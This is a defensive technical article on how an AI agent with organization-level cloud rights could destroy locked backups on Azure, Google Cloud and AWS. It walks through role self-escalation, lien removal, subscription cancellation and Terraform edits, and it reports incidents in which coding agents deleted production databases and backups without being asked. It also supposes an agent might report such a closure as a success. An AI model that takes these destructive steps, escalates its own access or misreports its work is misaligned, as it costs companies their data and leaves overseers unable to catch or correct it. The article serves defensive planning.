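After copying the company's data, the group deleted disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, and protection containers, which are the groups of machines or workloads that a Recovery Services vault backs up. It mainly targeted storage accounts, which hold files and other data, and deleted as many as it could.

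Resource locks and immutability policies on Azure Storage blocked some deletions. The group removed several of each and continued deleting, but other immutability policies stayed in place. Microsoft does not say why, but storage policies can also be unlocked or locked, so the ones the group removed were probably unlocked.

The group tried to make the remaining data unreadable by encrypting it with a new key and then deleting that key. Microsoft points out that Key Vault's soft delete lets the owner recover a deleted key, which should defeat this tactic.

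Microsoft does not say whether any of the Recovery Services vaults were immutable or whether soft delete saved their backups, so the case provides no direct evidence of whether a locked vault would withstand such an attack. It does show what an intruder with Owner rights will try to delete, and that removable protections do not stop such an intruder.

Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant sign-in for important applications and separate, cloud-only accounts for Global Administrators. It also advises companies to make sure every privileged user has registered a second sign-in factor. To protect data, it recommends immutable blob storage, resource locks, backups of blobs and virtual machines, and purge protection for keys. However, the group had deleted several resource locks, and Microsoft does not specify locked immutability, which would probably have made the most difference here. Microsoft's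 security products can also raise an alert when someone elevates their access or deletes backups in a suspicious way, but by then the intruder may need only minutes to empty an unprotected storage account.

### Cancelling the backup subscription

Even if the vault is locked, the agent can still cancel the subscription that contains it. According to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, this requires the Owner role "without a condition", meaning the role assignment has no limits attached. The agent can assign itself that role, then cancel the subscription in the portal or through infrastructure code.

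Microsoft recommends backing up data and deleting resources before cancelling a subscription, but requires neither. Cancelling disables the subscription's services, so virtual machines stop and storage becomes read-only.

Cancelling and deleting a subscription are separate steps. The option to delete appears 3 days after cancellation, or 7 days if the customer bought the subscription through a Microsoft sales team or partner. Before deleting the subscription, an Owner must delete every resource in it. A locked vault with unexpired recovery points should prevent manual deletion of the subscription because nobody can empty the vault. Microsoft gives a similar example involving immutable blobs.

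Azure automatically deletes a cancelled subscription after 90 days, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about when the data inside it is deleted. According to the cancellation instructions, Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days before deleting the data. In its description of its contractual commitments, Microsoft promises, for the services covered, to keep the data for 90 days and then delete it, "including any cached or backup copies", within another 90 days.

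| Days after cancellation | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Services stop and storage becomes read-only |
| 3 or 7 | An Owner can delete the subscription if no resources are left |
| 30 | Earliest permanent deletion of data, according to the cancellation instructions |
| 90 | Azure deletes the subscription automatically |
| 180 | Latest deletion of data under the contractual commitment, for the services covered |

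A customer who accidentally cancels a pay-as-you-go subscription can reactivate it in the portal. Customers with other subscription types must contact Microsoft Support within 90 days. Support can also remove a subscription on request, and the customer then has only seven days to reactivate it. An intruder who persuaded Support to do this could greatly shorten the time for recovery.

Microsoft's cancellation instructions do not mention backup vaults, so it is unclear from them whether a customer can restore from a vault while the subscription is cancelled, or whether a locked vault delays the automatic deletion on day 90. The instructions also don't explain what happens to immutable blobs on that day. AWS states that it deletes the contents of a closed account even if the vault is locked.

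Microsoft strengthened protection for one kind of backup on 17 February 2026, when it began blocking customers from deleting an Azure SQL logical server, which groups databases, while the server has immutable long-term backups. This rule covers server deletion and does not establish what happens when the whole subscription ends.

A company should assume that a locked vault will be deleted with its subscription, possibly as early as 30 days after cancellation. If the company keeps backups for 365 days, the newest one could lose between 275 and 335 days of its retention period. The company should set up a cancellation alert outside the tenant and reactivate the subscription immediately, without waiting for Microsoft's deletion warnings, which may go to a mailbox that the agent manages.

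### Moving the vault or transferring its subscription

Moving the vault to another subscription in advance would leave it within the Global Administrator's reach, because Microsoft allows such moves only within the same tenant. Microsoft also blocks the move if the vault contains cross-subscription backups of virtual machines or uses a customer-managed key, so the example company could not move its vault.

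A company could instead transfer the whole backup subscription to another tenant. Microsoft lists security isolation among the reasons for doing this. The person making the transfer must have a user account in both tenants and own the billing account. They also need the Owner role, assigned directly and without conditions, not through a group or Privileged Identity Management. Subscriptions bought through Microsoft's Cloud Solution Provider programme cannot change tenants. A company can also set a policy that blocks transfers, which would prevent both theft of the subscription and a move made to protect the backups.

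Transferring a subscription to another tenant permanently deletes all its role assignments and custom roles, including those the old tenant's administrators used. On AWS, by contrast, the old management account's administrator role can remain after a move. At first, only the user who accepted the transfer can manage the resources. But storage access keys and some other credentials keep working, so the new owner must replace them to shut out the old administrators completely.

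Microsoft gives no fixed waiting period for a transfer, but warns that it may require downtime and that the company cannot go back afterwards. The new owner has to rebuild several things:

- All Azure Policy rules and assignments are lost, and the company must import and assign them again.
- The company must export its resource locks beforehand so that it can recreate them.
- Managed identities, which Azure services use to sign in to each other, stop working until somebody re-enables or recreates them.
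- Key vaults still refer to the old tenant, so the company must update them and their access rules.

Key vaults need the most care. Microsoft warns that the transfer could make encrypted data unrecoverable if the data depends on a key vault that is also moving. Its examples are storage accounts and SQL databases, but a company that encrypts its backup vault with a customer-managed key should expect the same risk. Microsoft suggests using a different key vault or temporarily disabling customer-managed keys before the move.

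Microsoft's list of affected resources includes neither Recovery Services vaults nor Backup vaults, but Microsoft says the list may be incomplete. Its instructions for moving vaults refer customers who want another tenant to the subscription transfer process, which implies that a vault can move with its subscription. Existing recovery points and the immutability lock will probably survive, since the vault stays in the same subscription, but the transfer instructions do not confirm this, so a company should try the process with a test vault first.

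New backups would probably stop after the transfer, because cross-subscription backup requires the virtual machine and the vault to be in the same tenant. The company would keep its old recovery points out of the agent's reach but would need another way to back up the production database. If it also transferred the production subscription, backups could resume, but people and programs that controlled the new tenant would have power over both subscriptions.

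## Google Cloud: organization administrators, backup vaults and deleted projects

On Google Cloud, the example company's database runs on a virtual machine in a production project. The nightly backup goes to a vault in a separate backup project in the same organization. The AI agent is an Organization Administrator. It cannot delete a backup from the vault before the backup's enforced retention period ends, but it can delete the project that contains the vault. The company then has 30 days to undo the deletion.

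### From the user directory to the backup project

A super administrator gave the agent its role. According to Google Cloud's *Access control for organization resources with IAM*, the Organization Administrator role does not include permission to delete a project or manage a backup vault.

Since the agent can assign roles to itself, it could make itself Owner of the backup project with one command. Google Cloud's *Recommended user groups and Identity and Access Management roles* states that organization administrators have access to all of a customer's resources.

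The backup project also inherits roles from the folders and organization above it, according to Google Cloud's *Manage access to projects, folders, and organizations*. If a developer became Owner of a folder years ago and somebody later creates the backup project there, the developer becomes an Owner of the backup project too. A check of the roles granted on the project itself would not show this inherited role.

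Google Cloud recommends a dedicated backup project, and the company should keep it out of folders where other people hold powerful roles.

A company can grant the Organization Administrator role on a single folder or project, despite the role's name. If the agent only had to manage production, the company could grant it the role on a folder that doesn't contain the backup project. In this example, the agent has the role on the whole organization.

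Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices* advises companies to keep super administrators out of the Organization Administrator group and to give them separate logins with physical security keys. This separation also helps with recovery, because the agent cannot revoke a super administrator's privileges, so a super administrator could remove the agent's role and start repairing the damage.

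### How long a vault protects a backup

Google's backup vaults resemble AWS's logically air-gapped vaults. Google Cloud stores the backups in a project that it manages, and customers can reach them only through its Backup and DR Service. By default, Google also owns the encryption key. A customer can use its own key instead, but only if it chooses one when it creates the vault.

Nobody can manually delete a backup until it is as old as the vault's minimum retention period, and Google Cloud says this rule applies to Google Cloud too.

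Lowering a vault's minimum retention period affects only backups made afterwards. So even in an unlocked vault, the agent can't reduce the minimum from 35 days to 1 and then delete last week's backups. On AWS, removing a governance lock exposes every copy in the vault to deletion at once.

Locking the minimum protects future backups. Without the lock, the agent could reduce both the minimum and the backup plan's retention period, and each new backup would expire after a day.

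A locked vault can still contain backups that people can delete. Suppose the vault's minimum retention period is 7 days and the backup plan keeps each nightly backup for 35. A vault administrator could delete the 28 backups that have passed the minimum. In October 2025 Google added a setting that protects each backup for the full period in its plan, but a company can turn it on only when it creates the vault. Locking a minimum of 35 days would also protect all 35 backups, and would prevent anyone from shortening the plan's retention period.

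An administrator can still raise a locked minimum, which creates a risk in the other direction. If the agent raised the retention period in the plan and then the vault's minimum to 99 years, the company would have to keep every later backup for 99 years. It could limit the cost only by noticing quickly and switching to a new vault.

### How a backup reaches another project

Each vault has a service agent, a Google-managed identity that acts for the backup service. To back up a virtual machine in another project, someone must grant the vault's service agent the Backup and DR Compute Engine Operator role in that project.

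A backup plan sets the schedule, the retention period and the vault. The company can create the plan in the backup project, where production administrators cannot edit it, but the plan must be in the same region as the machine. The company can later change most of the plan's settings, but not which vault it uses. Since April 2026, virtual machines can have hourly backups, so the company could lose about an hour's worth of transactions instead of almost a day's worth.

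An administrator of the production project could revoke the service agent's role, which should stop new backups but leave existing ones in the vault. The agent, acting at the organization level, could do the same. If nobody noticed, the existing backups would expire one by one, as they would on AWS.

To restore the machine, the service agent needs the same role in the project that will receive the restored copy. Google Cloud allows this to be a different project from the original, so the company could create an empty project and grant the role there in advance. This would save time if an intruder controlled production.

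Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, works a little differently. A backup plan attached to a database replaces the database's own backup settings. The settings and backups then belong to the backup project, and Google Cloud says the backups are protected if somebody deletes the production project.

### Which resources a vault accepts

The longest enforced retention period depends on the type of resource.

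| Resource | Longest enforced retention |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines and their disks | 99 years |
| Filestore (shared file storage) | 99 years |
| Cloud SQL databases | 10 years |
| AlloyDB databases | 365 days, or 35 days for logs |

Google added support for one type of NetApp storage volume on 17 November 2026. Vaults also accept backups of Oracle and SQL Server databases and of VMware virtual machines, but only through an older management console that Google is retiring. According to Google Cloud's *Backup and DR release notes* (2026), customers cannot make new backups through that console after 30 September 2027, and support for standard restores ends on 31 March 2028. If a company makes an Oracle backup today and locks it for five years, the backup could outlast support for standard restores.

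Previously, a backup usually had to stay in the same region as its source. Google made backups to other regions generally available for virtual machines, disks and Filestore in June 2026, for AlloyDB in September and for Cloud SQL on 30 October. Some of Google's compatibility tables do not yet show these changes.

### Backups across organizations

A vault's access restriction determines where backups can come from and where people can restore them. The person creating the vault chooses one of four settings, and nobody can change it later:

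- Only the vault's own project.
- Only the vault's own organization, which is the default.
- Only the vault's own organization, except for resources that use the older management console.
- Any project in any organization.

Unlike AWS Backup, Google lets a vault with the last setting accept a backup from a project in a different organization, and lets a company restore that backup outside the vault's organization. The same setting removes a barrier to theft, because an intruder with enough rights over the vault could restore the customer database into their own project. Under the default, Google denies access "to or from resources outside your current organization", according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*.

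A company that doesn't choose this setting when it creates its vault gets the default. If it later wants to back up across organizations, it needs a new vault, and the old backups stay in the original one until they expire.

### Shutting down the backup project

Google uses "shut down" and "delete" for the same operation on a project. Anyone with permission to delete the project can do this, and the project becomes unusable immediately. After a 30-day recovery period, Google permanently deletes the project and all its resources (Google Cloud, *Delete and restore projects*).

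Google emails whoever started the deletion and any technical contacts the company has registered. Here the agent would have started the deletion, and it could also remove the technical contacts, because the Organization Administrator role includes permission to delete them. A company should not rely on this email alone.

A project's owners can restore it during the 30 days. The agent could remove their roles before shutting the project down, but a super administrator could presumably appoint a new owner, who could restore it.

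Restoring the project does not reconnect its billing account. Somebody has to do that by hand, and may have to wait a few hours before it works. Some services can take up to 36 hours to work fully again. If the agent has also damaged production, the company might be without its database for a day or two even if it reacts immediately.

Google tells customers to delete all backups and vaults before they delete a project. Customers cannot do this while a vault holds a backup that has not reached its minimum retention period, and Google does not explain what happens to that backup if the project is deleted anyway. Its rule that everything in a deleted project is removed after 30 days has no stated exception for vaults. Google's promise to enforce retention covers only manual deletion, so it probably does not apply when a project is deleted. The stored data might survive for a while in Google's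 own project, but the customer would no longer have a vault to restore it from.

This example assumes that the vault's contents are deleted with the project. Suppose the company keeps each nightly backup for 365 days, and the agent shuts down the project on 1 March, just after a backup arrives. The company can restore the project until about 31 March. At that point, 335 backups would still be within their retention periods, and the newest would be deleted 335 days early. With 35-day retention, the company would lose five backups early.

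### Project liens

A lien is a marker on a project that blocks the project's deletion until somebody removes the marker. According to Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens*, the permission to delete the project is the only one a lien can restrict, so a lien doesn't stop people from changing roles, editing backup plans or deleting unprotected backups.

Until recently, companies had to place liens on their backup projects themselves. Since 1 November 2026, Google has automatically placed a lien on every project whose vault holds backups under enforced retention. This is an improvement because the companies most likely to delete a backup project by mistake are probably also the ones that never added a lien.

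Google has given conflicting accounts of how well a lien protects a project. Google Cloud earlier advised customers to place liens on their backup projects so that vaults would remain intact "even if a high-level account is compromised". A newer tutorial, Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager*, warns that a project's owners can remove the lien and then delete the project. The newer account is right, because the Owner role includes permission to remove liens, as does a narrower role called Project Lien Modifier.

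### Whether a lien stops the agent

Suppose a manager asks the agent to delete unused projects and, as could happen on AWS, it includes the backup project.

1. The agent tries to shut down the project. Google refuses, because the Organization Administrator role does not include permission to delete projects.
2. The agent makes itself Owner of the project and tries again. This time the lien blocks the deletion.
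3. It lists the project's liens and deletes the one it finds.
4. It shuts down the project, and the 30 days begin.

The lien adds only the third step, which takes two short commands. It cannot stop an Organization Administrator who is determined to delete the project.

A lien may still prevent the accident, because it can include a written reason from which a person or agent blocked by it can learn that the project holds protected backups. A careful agent would then stop and ask the manager, but one that treats the refusal as another permission problem would carry on, as it did after the first refusal.

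Google suggests that a company require a second person's approval before anyone can change a lien. The company removes all permanent grants of the Owner and Project Lien Modifier roles. It then creates a role that can only change liens, and uses Google's Privileged Access Manager to grant that role for a short period, such as an hour, after someone else approves the request.

The approval process works well against a project administrator, but the agent could bypass it by granting itself the Owner role directly. Google's tutorial lists Organization Administrator among the roles that can change these assignments. For the approval process to be effective, nobody should hold the Organization Administrator role permanently either, and super administrators could still grant it.

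An alert would help more in this example. Google recommends one that fires whenever anybody changes a role assignment. Here it would fire in step 2, before the agent touches the lien. The paid tiers of Security Command Center, Google's threat-detection product, can also report the deletion of vaults, backup plans and stored backups. Neither alert blocks anything, so the first should go to somebody outside the agent's control who has the authority to remove its role.

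### Locked storage buckets

Some companies export their databases to files in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. They cannot protect these files with a backup vault, but they can use a feature called Bucket Lock.

If a company sets a retention period on a storage bucket, Google refuses to delete or replace any file in the bucket before the file reaches that age. Unlike a vault's minimum, the period also applies to files already in the bucket. Anyone with the right permission can shorten or remove the period until the company locks it. After that, nobody can shorten or remove it, and nobody can delete the bucket until every file in it has reached the required age.

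Unlike many of the locks described so far, Bucket Lock also protects the encryption key. If a customer-managed key encrypts files in a locked bucket, Google Cloud does not let anyone destroy that version of the key until the files' retention periods end. An AWS vault lock does not protect the key in this way. Google states this rule for buckets, and a company that uses its own key for a backup vault should not assume that the rule applies there too.

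Locking a bucket also puts a lien on its project, with the same weakness as any other lien. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *How can i delete a bucket with retention policy?*, a user wanted to unlock a bucket they had locked. The only options in the reply were to wait for every file to expire or to delete the entire project.

After a project is shut down, the data in its storage buckets may be deleted sooner than its other resources. Google warns that Cloud Storage might delete a bucket's data after 7 days if the bucket has soft delete, and immediately if it does not. Google mentions no exception for locked buckets. Without soft delete, a file under a ten-year lock could therefore be gone on the day the agent removes the lien and shuts down the project, even if the company restores the project the next morning. Keeping exports in a locked bucket in the same project as the vault would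 not protect against project deletion, and the exports might be lost first.

### Changes to organization policy

Organization policies limit how people can configure resources, whatever their roles allow. For example, a company could require every new vault to have a minimum retention period of at least 35 days. An Organization Administrator can view these policies but not change them. To change them, the agent would first have to give itself the Organization Policy Administrator role.

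Removing such a policy should not weaken a vault that is already locked, because the lock is set on the vault itself. But people could then create weaker vaults, and a new backup plan could send its backups to them.

Adding a policy could do more damage. According to Google Cloud's *Custom organization policy integration*, a policy can restrict individual backups and the links between backup plans and the resources they protect. A badly written policy might therefore stop new backups across the organization.

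Policies can also block restores. Some companies require all virtual machines to be Shielded VMs, which check that nobody has tampered with their startup software. Google announced in April 2026 that its backup service supports these machines during a restore, so customers no longer have to change their policies first. Other policies, such as a limit on permitted regions, might still block a restore, and the company would find out only by testing a restore.

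### Disabled billing

A lien does not prevent anyone from disabling billing. Google Cloud warns that disabling billing shuts down all billable services in a project and may lead to the deletion of resources. Closing a billing account does the same to every project that uses it. If the production and backup projects share a billing account, closing it could stop billable services in both.

In *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, a post on Google's forum, Odunsi reported that a company's virtual machines had disappeared after billing was turned back on. According to the reply, Google might delete some resources while a billing account is closed and might not be able to recover them fully. The post does not establish why these machines were missing, and it concerns running machines rather than backups.

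Google gives no separate rule for backup vaults, so outsiders cannot be sure how long a vault survives without billing. A short interruption seems unlikely to destroy backups under enforced retention, but new backups would probably stop immediately. To reduce the risk, a company could pay for the backup project through a separate billing account that the agent cannot manage, and have somebody check that the payments go through.

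### Moving the project to another organization

A company that no longer trusts its Organization Administrators might want to move the backup project to a second organization. That organization needs its own user directory, which the company should set up in advance.

After the move, roles that people inherited from the old organization should no longer apply to the project, but roles granted on the project itself may remain. If the agent has made itself Owner of the backup project, somebody should remove that role before the move and check again afterwards.

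The stored backups will probably survive because the vault stays in the same project. Google does not confirm this, or explain how the vault's permanent access restriction behaves when its organization changes. Under the default setting, the new organization presumably becomes the "current" one. The vault would then reject backups from production, which is still in the old organization, and the company could restore its database only inside the new organization. A vault that allows access from any organization should avoid both problems, but the company would have to choose that setting when creating the vault and accept a greater risk of theft.

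The lien should stay in place and not block the move, since it restricts only deletion. All of this is worth testing with a test project and a vault with a one-day minimum retention period.

An intruder could attempt the same move to take the backups away from the company. The 30-day recovery period would not help, because nobody would have deleted anything.

### Deletion on the three clouds

In all three clouds, an administrator can start the deletion of an account, subscription or project that contains a locked vault.

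| What the administrator ends | Time to undo it | What happens to locked backups |
|---|---|---|
| AWS account | 90 days | AWS deletes them when the 90 days end |
| Azure subscription | Up to 90 days, but Microsoft may delete data after 30 | Microsoft's cancellation instructions do not mention backup vaults |
| Google Cloud project | 30 days | Google deletes all the project's resources and mentions no exception for vaults |

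Google allows the least time, but it is the only one of the three that makes an administrator remove a block (a lien) first by default. That favours Google if the likely cause is a mistake, but the 60 extra days on AWS are more useful against an intruder or an agent that removes the lien.

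## How AI agents come to hold organization-level powers

The example company gave its AI agent administrator rights in the management account on purpose. An agent can also get such rights by accident, when it runs commands under a person's login or edits files that a program with more permissions acts on. In 2026, coding agents deleted two companies' production databases in this way, along with every recent backup the companies could see.

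### Sessions, pipelines and operations roles

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands on its user's computer. When an engineer signs in to AWS on the command line, later commands in that session use the engineer's credentials, whether the engineer or the agent runs them. If the engineer is an administrator in the management account, the agent can close the backup account with one command, and the activity log will show the engineer's name.

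The engineer may not need to be signed in. People often leave access tokens in files, and an agent that can read those files can use the tokens.

An agent can also gain these powers through a pipeline, a program that automatically applies whatever a shared set of files describes. The forum post *What is the proper pattern for AWS Account management with AWS Organizations?* describes a pipeline that runs regularly to create AWS accounts and correct settings that have drifted. An agent that maintains such files needs no cloud login of its own, because once somebody accepts its change, the pipeline carries it out using its own permissions.

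Companies also give agents their own roles for operations work, such as cutting costs or fixing outages. AWS runs servers for this purpose that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. According to AWS, an agent can call more than 15,000 AWS operations through the company's main MCP server. The agent has the same permissions as the login it uses, and the server doesn't restrict them by default.

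### Why a pipeline that opens accounts can often close them

AWS has separate permissions for creating, removing and closing accounts. A company could therefore let a pipeline create accounts and nothing else, but many pipelines have broader rights.

One reason is that teams want the code that creates accounts to delete them too. In *TerraformでAWSアカウントを作るのは簡単だけど削除はひと手間かかったのは昔の話* (2022), the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod welcomed a feature that makes it easy to create a test account and delete it afterward. A pipeline can do this only if it has permission to close accounts.

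The pipeline also has to act from the management account. Pulumi, a tool for managing cloud resources through code, requires this for AWS accounts, and AWS's *remove-account-from-organization* command works only from there. Since SCPs don't restrict the management account, the company has to limit the pipeline's own permissions.

A pipeline that cannot close accounts may still be able to enter them. It usually has to set up each new account, and the administrator role that AWS creates there is convenient for this. Gruntwork, which sells ready-made account pipelines, tells customers to keep the pipeline's roles until an account is fully closed, so that the pipeline can still destroy resources inside it. Gruntwork also tells them to close accounts by hand in the AWS console, which it considers more reliable. A company that follows this advice can withhold the closing permission from the pipeline,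 so that a mistaken request to close the backup account fails.

### How deleting a few lines can delete an account

HashiCorp's Terraform lets users describe cloud resources in text files instead of setting them up by hand, a practice called infrastructure as code. It keeps a record of the resources it manages, called the state, and compares the files with it on each run. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform creates resources that appear only in the files and destroys those that appear only in the state.

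Suppose the example company describes its backup account like this:

```
resource "aws_organizations_account" "backup" {
  name              = "backup"
  email             = "aws-backup@example.com"
  close_on_deletion = true

  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

While `prevent_destroy` is in the file, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the account, including one from `terraform destroy`, the command that deletes everything a set of files describes. But Terraform does not save this setting in the state, so if the agent deletes the account's whole block, it also deletes the protection, and the next run closes the account.

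An engineer who wants Terraform to stop managing the account without closing it can replace the block with a `removed` block that contains `destroy = false`. An agent that knows only that the lines look unused might not do this.

Terraform can plan to destroy an account after an edit to lines that don't mention one. *Avoid Destroying AWS Organization Account*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, describes a company that generates one test account for each person on a list of users. When someone leaves and is taken off the list, their account also drops out of the configuration, so Terraform plans to destroy it. The company knew about the problem and wanted a way to keep the accounts. An agent removing departing staff from the list might not realize that the edit affects their accounts.

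### The same deletion on three clouds

Terraform has a resource type for each cloud's basic unit, but destroying one has different effects on each cloud.

| | AWS member account | Azure subscription | Google Cloud project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform resource | `aws_organizations_account` | `azurerm_subscription` | `google_project` |
| Default result of destroying it | The account leaves the organization | Azure cancels the subscription if it is empty | The command fails |
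| Setting that changes the result | `close_on_deletion` | `prevent_cancellation_on_destroy` | `deletion_policy` |
| Default value | `false` | `false` | `PREVENT` |
| Result of the other values | `true` closes the account | `true` prevents the cancellation | `DELETE` deletes the project; `ABANDON` leaves it running but unmanaged |

On AWS, neither value of the flag keeps the account where it is. With `false`, Terraform tries to remove the account from the organization, which would end the nightly copies. That may fail if the account lacks payment details, but Classmethod points out that closing an account doesn't require them. Setting the flag to `true`, which closes the account, therefore makes the deletion both more harmful and more likely to succeed. It could close two accounts, because AWS also closes any linked GovCloud account, which is for US government work.

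By default, the Azure resource cancels the subscription. Pulumi's *Subscription* (2026), which documents the equivalent resource in Pulumi's tool, adds that the resource cannot do this while the subscription contains other resources. Since nobody can empty a locked vault early, Terraform should be unable to cancel the example company's backup subscription. Microsoft's own cancellation process does not require an empty subscription. An agent that Terraform blocked could look for another method, such as the experimental cancel command in Microsoft's *az account subscription*.

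Google's default is the safest of the three. *Announcing Terraform Google Provider 6.0.0* (Chadha and Thornton, 2024) introduced `PREVENT` as the default for projects to stop accidental deletions. According to Google Cloud's *Deletion policy*, Terraform reads this setting from the state, so deleting the project's lines from the configuration doesn't remove the protection. To delete the project, someone must first change the policy to `DELETE` and apply that change. However, other Google resources usually default to `DELETE`, so a company should check the setting on its vaults and backup plans separately.

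Azure's setting should also stay in effect if someone deletes the subscription's lines, because it is in a separate block that covers the whole configuration. AWS has no equivalent, so a careless edit is most dangerous there.

All these settings affect only what Terraform does. An agent with the same credentials could send the request directly to the cloud provider.

### A plan to reject

Terraform can print a plan of its changes before making them. Suppose a manager asks the agent to tidy the company's account files, and it deletes the backup account's block. Shortened, the plan would look like this:

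```
  # aws_organizations_account.backup will be destroyed
  - resource "aws_organizations_account" "backup" {
      - close_on_deletion = true -> null
      - id                = "222222222222" -> null
      - name              = "backup" -> null
      - status            = "ACTIVE" -> null
    }

Plan: 0 to add, 6 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A reviewer should reject this Terraform plan. The third line means that AWS will close the account, which contains a vault with 35 copies of the customer database. The last line counts only one deletion because Terraform counts only the objects it manages, which don't include the copies.

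If the third line were `false`, the reviewer should still reject the plan, because the account would leave the organization and the nightly copies would stop. A plan showing "1 to add, 1 to destroy" can be just as dangerous. When Terraform cannot change a setting on an existing resource, it destroys the resource and creates a new one. A new backup account would contain no backups.

A busy reviewer might miss one deletion among dozens of harmless changes, so the pipeline could stop whenever a plan would destroy an account, subscription or project, and wait for a named person to approve it. The company should keep that check where the agent can't edit it.

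### DataTalks.Club

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), describes how the agent deleted the systems behind DataTalks.Club, a course platform with two and a half years of student work.

Grigorev had added the new website to the platform's existing Terraform setup, against the agent's advice to keep the two separate, which saved him perhaps $5–10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated everything as new and started building duplicates. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the Terraform folder over from the old computer.

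The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real platform. It then ran `terraform destroy`, explaining that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

The accident began with a small setup mistake on a new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but the database would have survived if the agent had not swapped the state files or if Grigorev had asked to see a plan first.

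The agent used Grigorev's own AWS access. The automated snapshots disappeared with the database, and AWS Support confirmed that the request was to delete everything. Support then found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. To get a faster response, he had moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS costs.

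Grigorev has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews each plan and runs it himself. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company, and its founder was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the production database and its backups with a single request, in 9 seconds.

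The agent had found a Railway token on the user's computer. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, which had no delay. Railway has since added one there.

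Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data, and that the request had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, though Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovered data came from them.

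In both cases, the credential that deleted the database could also reach the backups, and the company got its data back only because the provider had a copy the company couldn't see. A copy in a separate account would probably have survived either deletion, unless the agent also had access to that account.

### Other cases

In July 2025, an AI coding agent on the software development platform Replit wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database software company Prisma cites this case and another in which an agent deleted 87 tables in response to a warning about a database's structure. Prisma was promoting a product that it says prevents such accidents, and it gives no details of the credentials or recovery in either case.

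Recovery has not always gone as well as it did for Grigorev and Crane. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season. Months of work were lost, and the show could not air.

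No known case involves an agent acting from an AWS management account or reaching an isolated vault. Grigorev does not say whether his AWS account belonged to an organization. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, so a less publicized example may exist. For now, the risk to isolated vaults is inferred from what the permissions allow and how agents have used narrower ones.

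### What changes when the administrator is an agent

An agent that closes an AWS account from the command line doesn't go through the confirmation that the console requires. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion after it began, so any human check has to happen before the command runs.

An agent can also have permission to do something that its user never wanted. Grigorev asked the agent to delete duplicates, and it deleted the originals. Nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. According to Abdelwahab, it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Access rules cannot prevent these mistakes if they allow the agent to delete the resource.

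Abdelwahab argues that people who make a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. Railway has a reason to emphasize the agent's part in the accident, and a tired engineer could have sent the same request with the same token. The DataTalks.Club agent had also recommended a better approach than the one its user chose. Agents may be no more careless than people on any one task, but they run many more commands, and people check fewer of them.

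A waiting period helps people undo a mistake only if somebody notices the mistake before the period ends. Grigorev found out quickly because his website was down. Closing the example company's backup account would cause no outage, so the 90 days for reopening it could pass without anyone trying to open the vault. A short waiting period can also run out over a weekend. If an agent deletes a Railway database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening.

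The agent may not report the problem either. In Antipov's case, the model acknowledged that it had destroyed the database. But an agent that mistook the backup account for an unused one would have no reason to report an error. Its report might list the account among several successful closures, with the monthly saving beside it. If the company also uses the agent to read its alerts and AWS emails, the agent could dismiss the closure notice as expected.

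The company could ask the agent for a list of every account it plans to close and have someone who knows the backups check the list. An independent alert for any closure would cover cases where the agent skips that step.

### Identifying calls that an agent makes

AWS adds two labels to requests that come through its managed MCP servers, so that a company's policies can treat them differently from a person's requests. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for all of these requests, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` identifies which server was used.

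The labels are useful when an engineer and an agent share a login. In one of AWS's examples, a policy lets an agent read files in storage buckets but not delete them. The example company could attach this rule to the agent's role in the management account:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "organizations:CloseAccount",
    "organizations:RemoveAccountFromOrganization"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
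  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

The rule would block both operations when the agent uses the MCP server. It would not block Claude Code from running an ordinary AWS command or Terraform on an engineer's computer, because those requests do not go through the server and so lack the label. The rule would not have blocked the DataTalks.Club deletion either.

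Companies could previously block agents by denying permissions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`. AWS warns that these denials no longer have any effect and that customers must rewrite them with the new labels. A company that has not updated such a rule may think its agents are still blocked.

AWS suggests using the labels in an SCP to block agents across an organization, but SCPs do not apply to the management account. A policy attached directly to the agent's role, like the one above, does work there. An agent with full administrator rights could remove that policy, though, so the company would also have to stop the agent from changing permissions.

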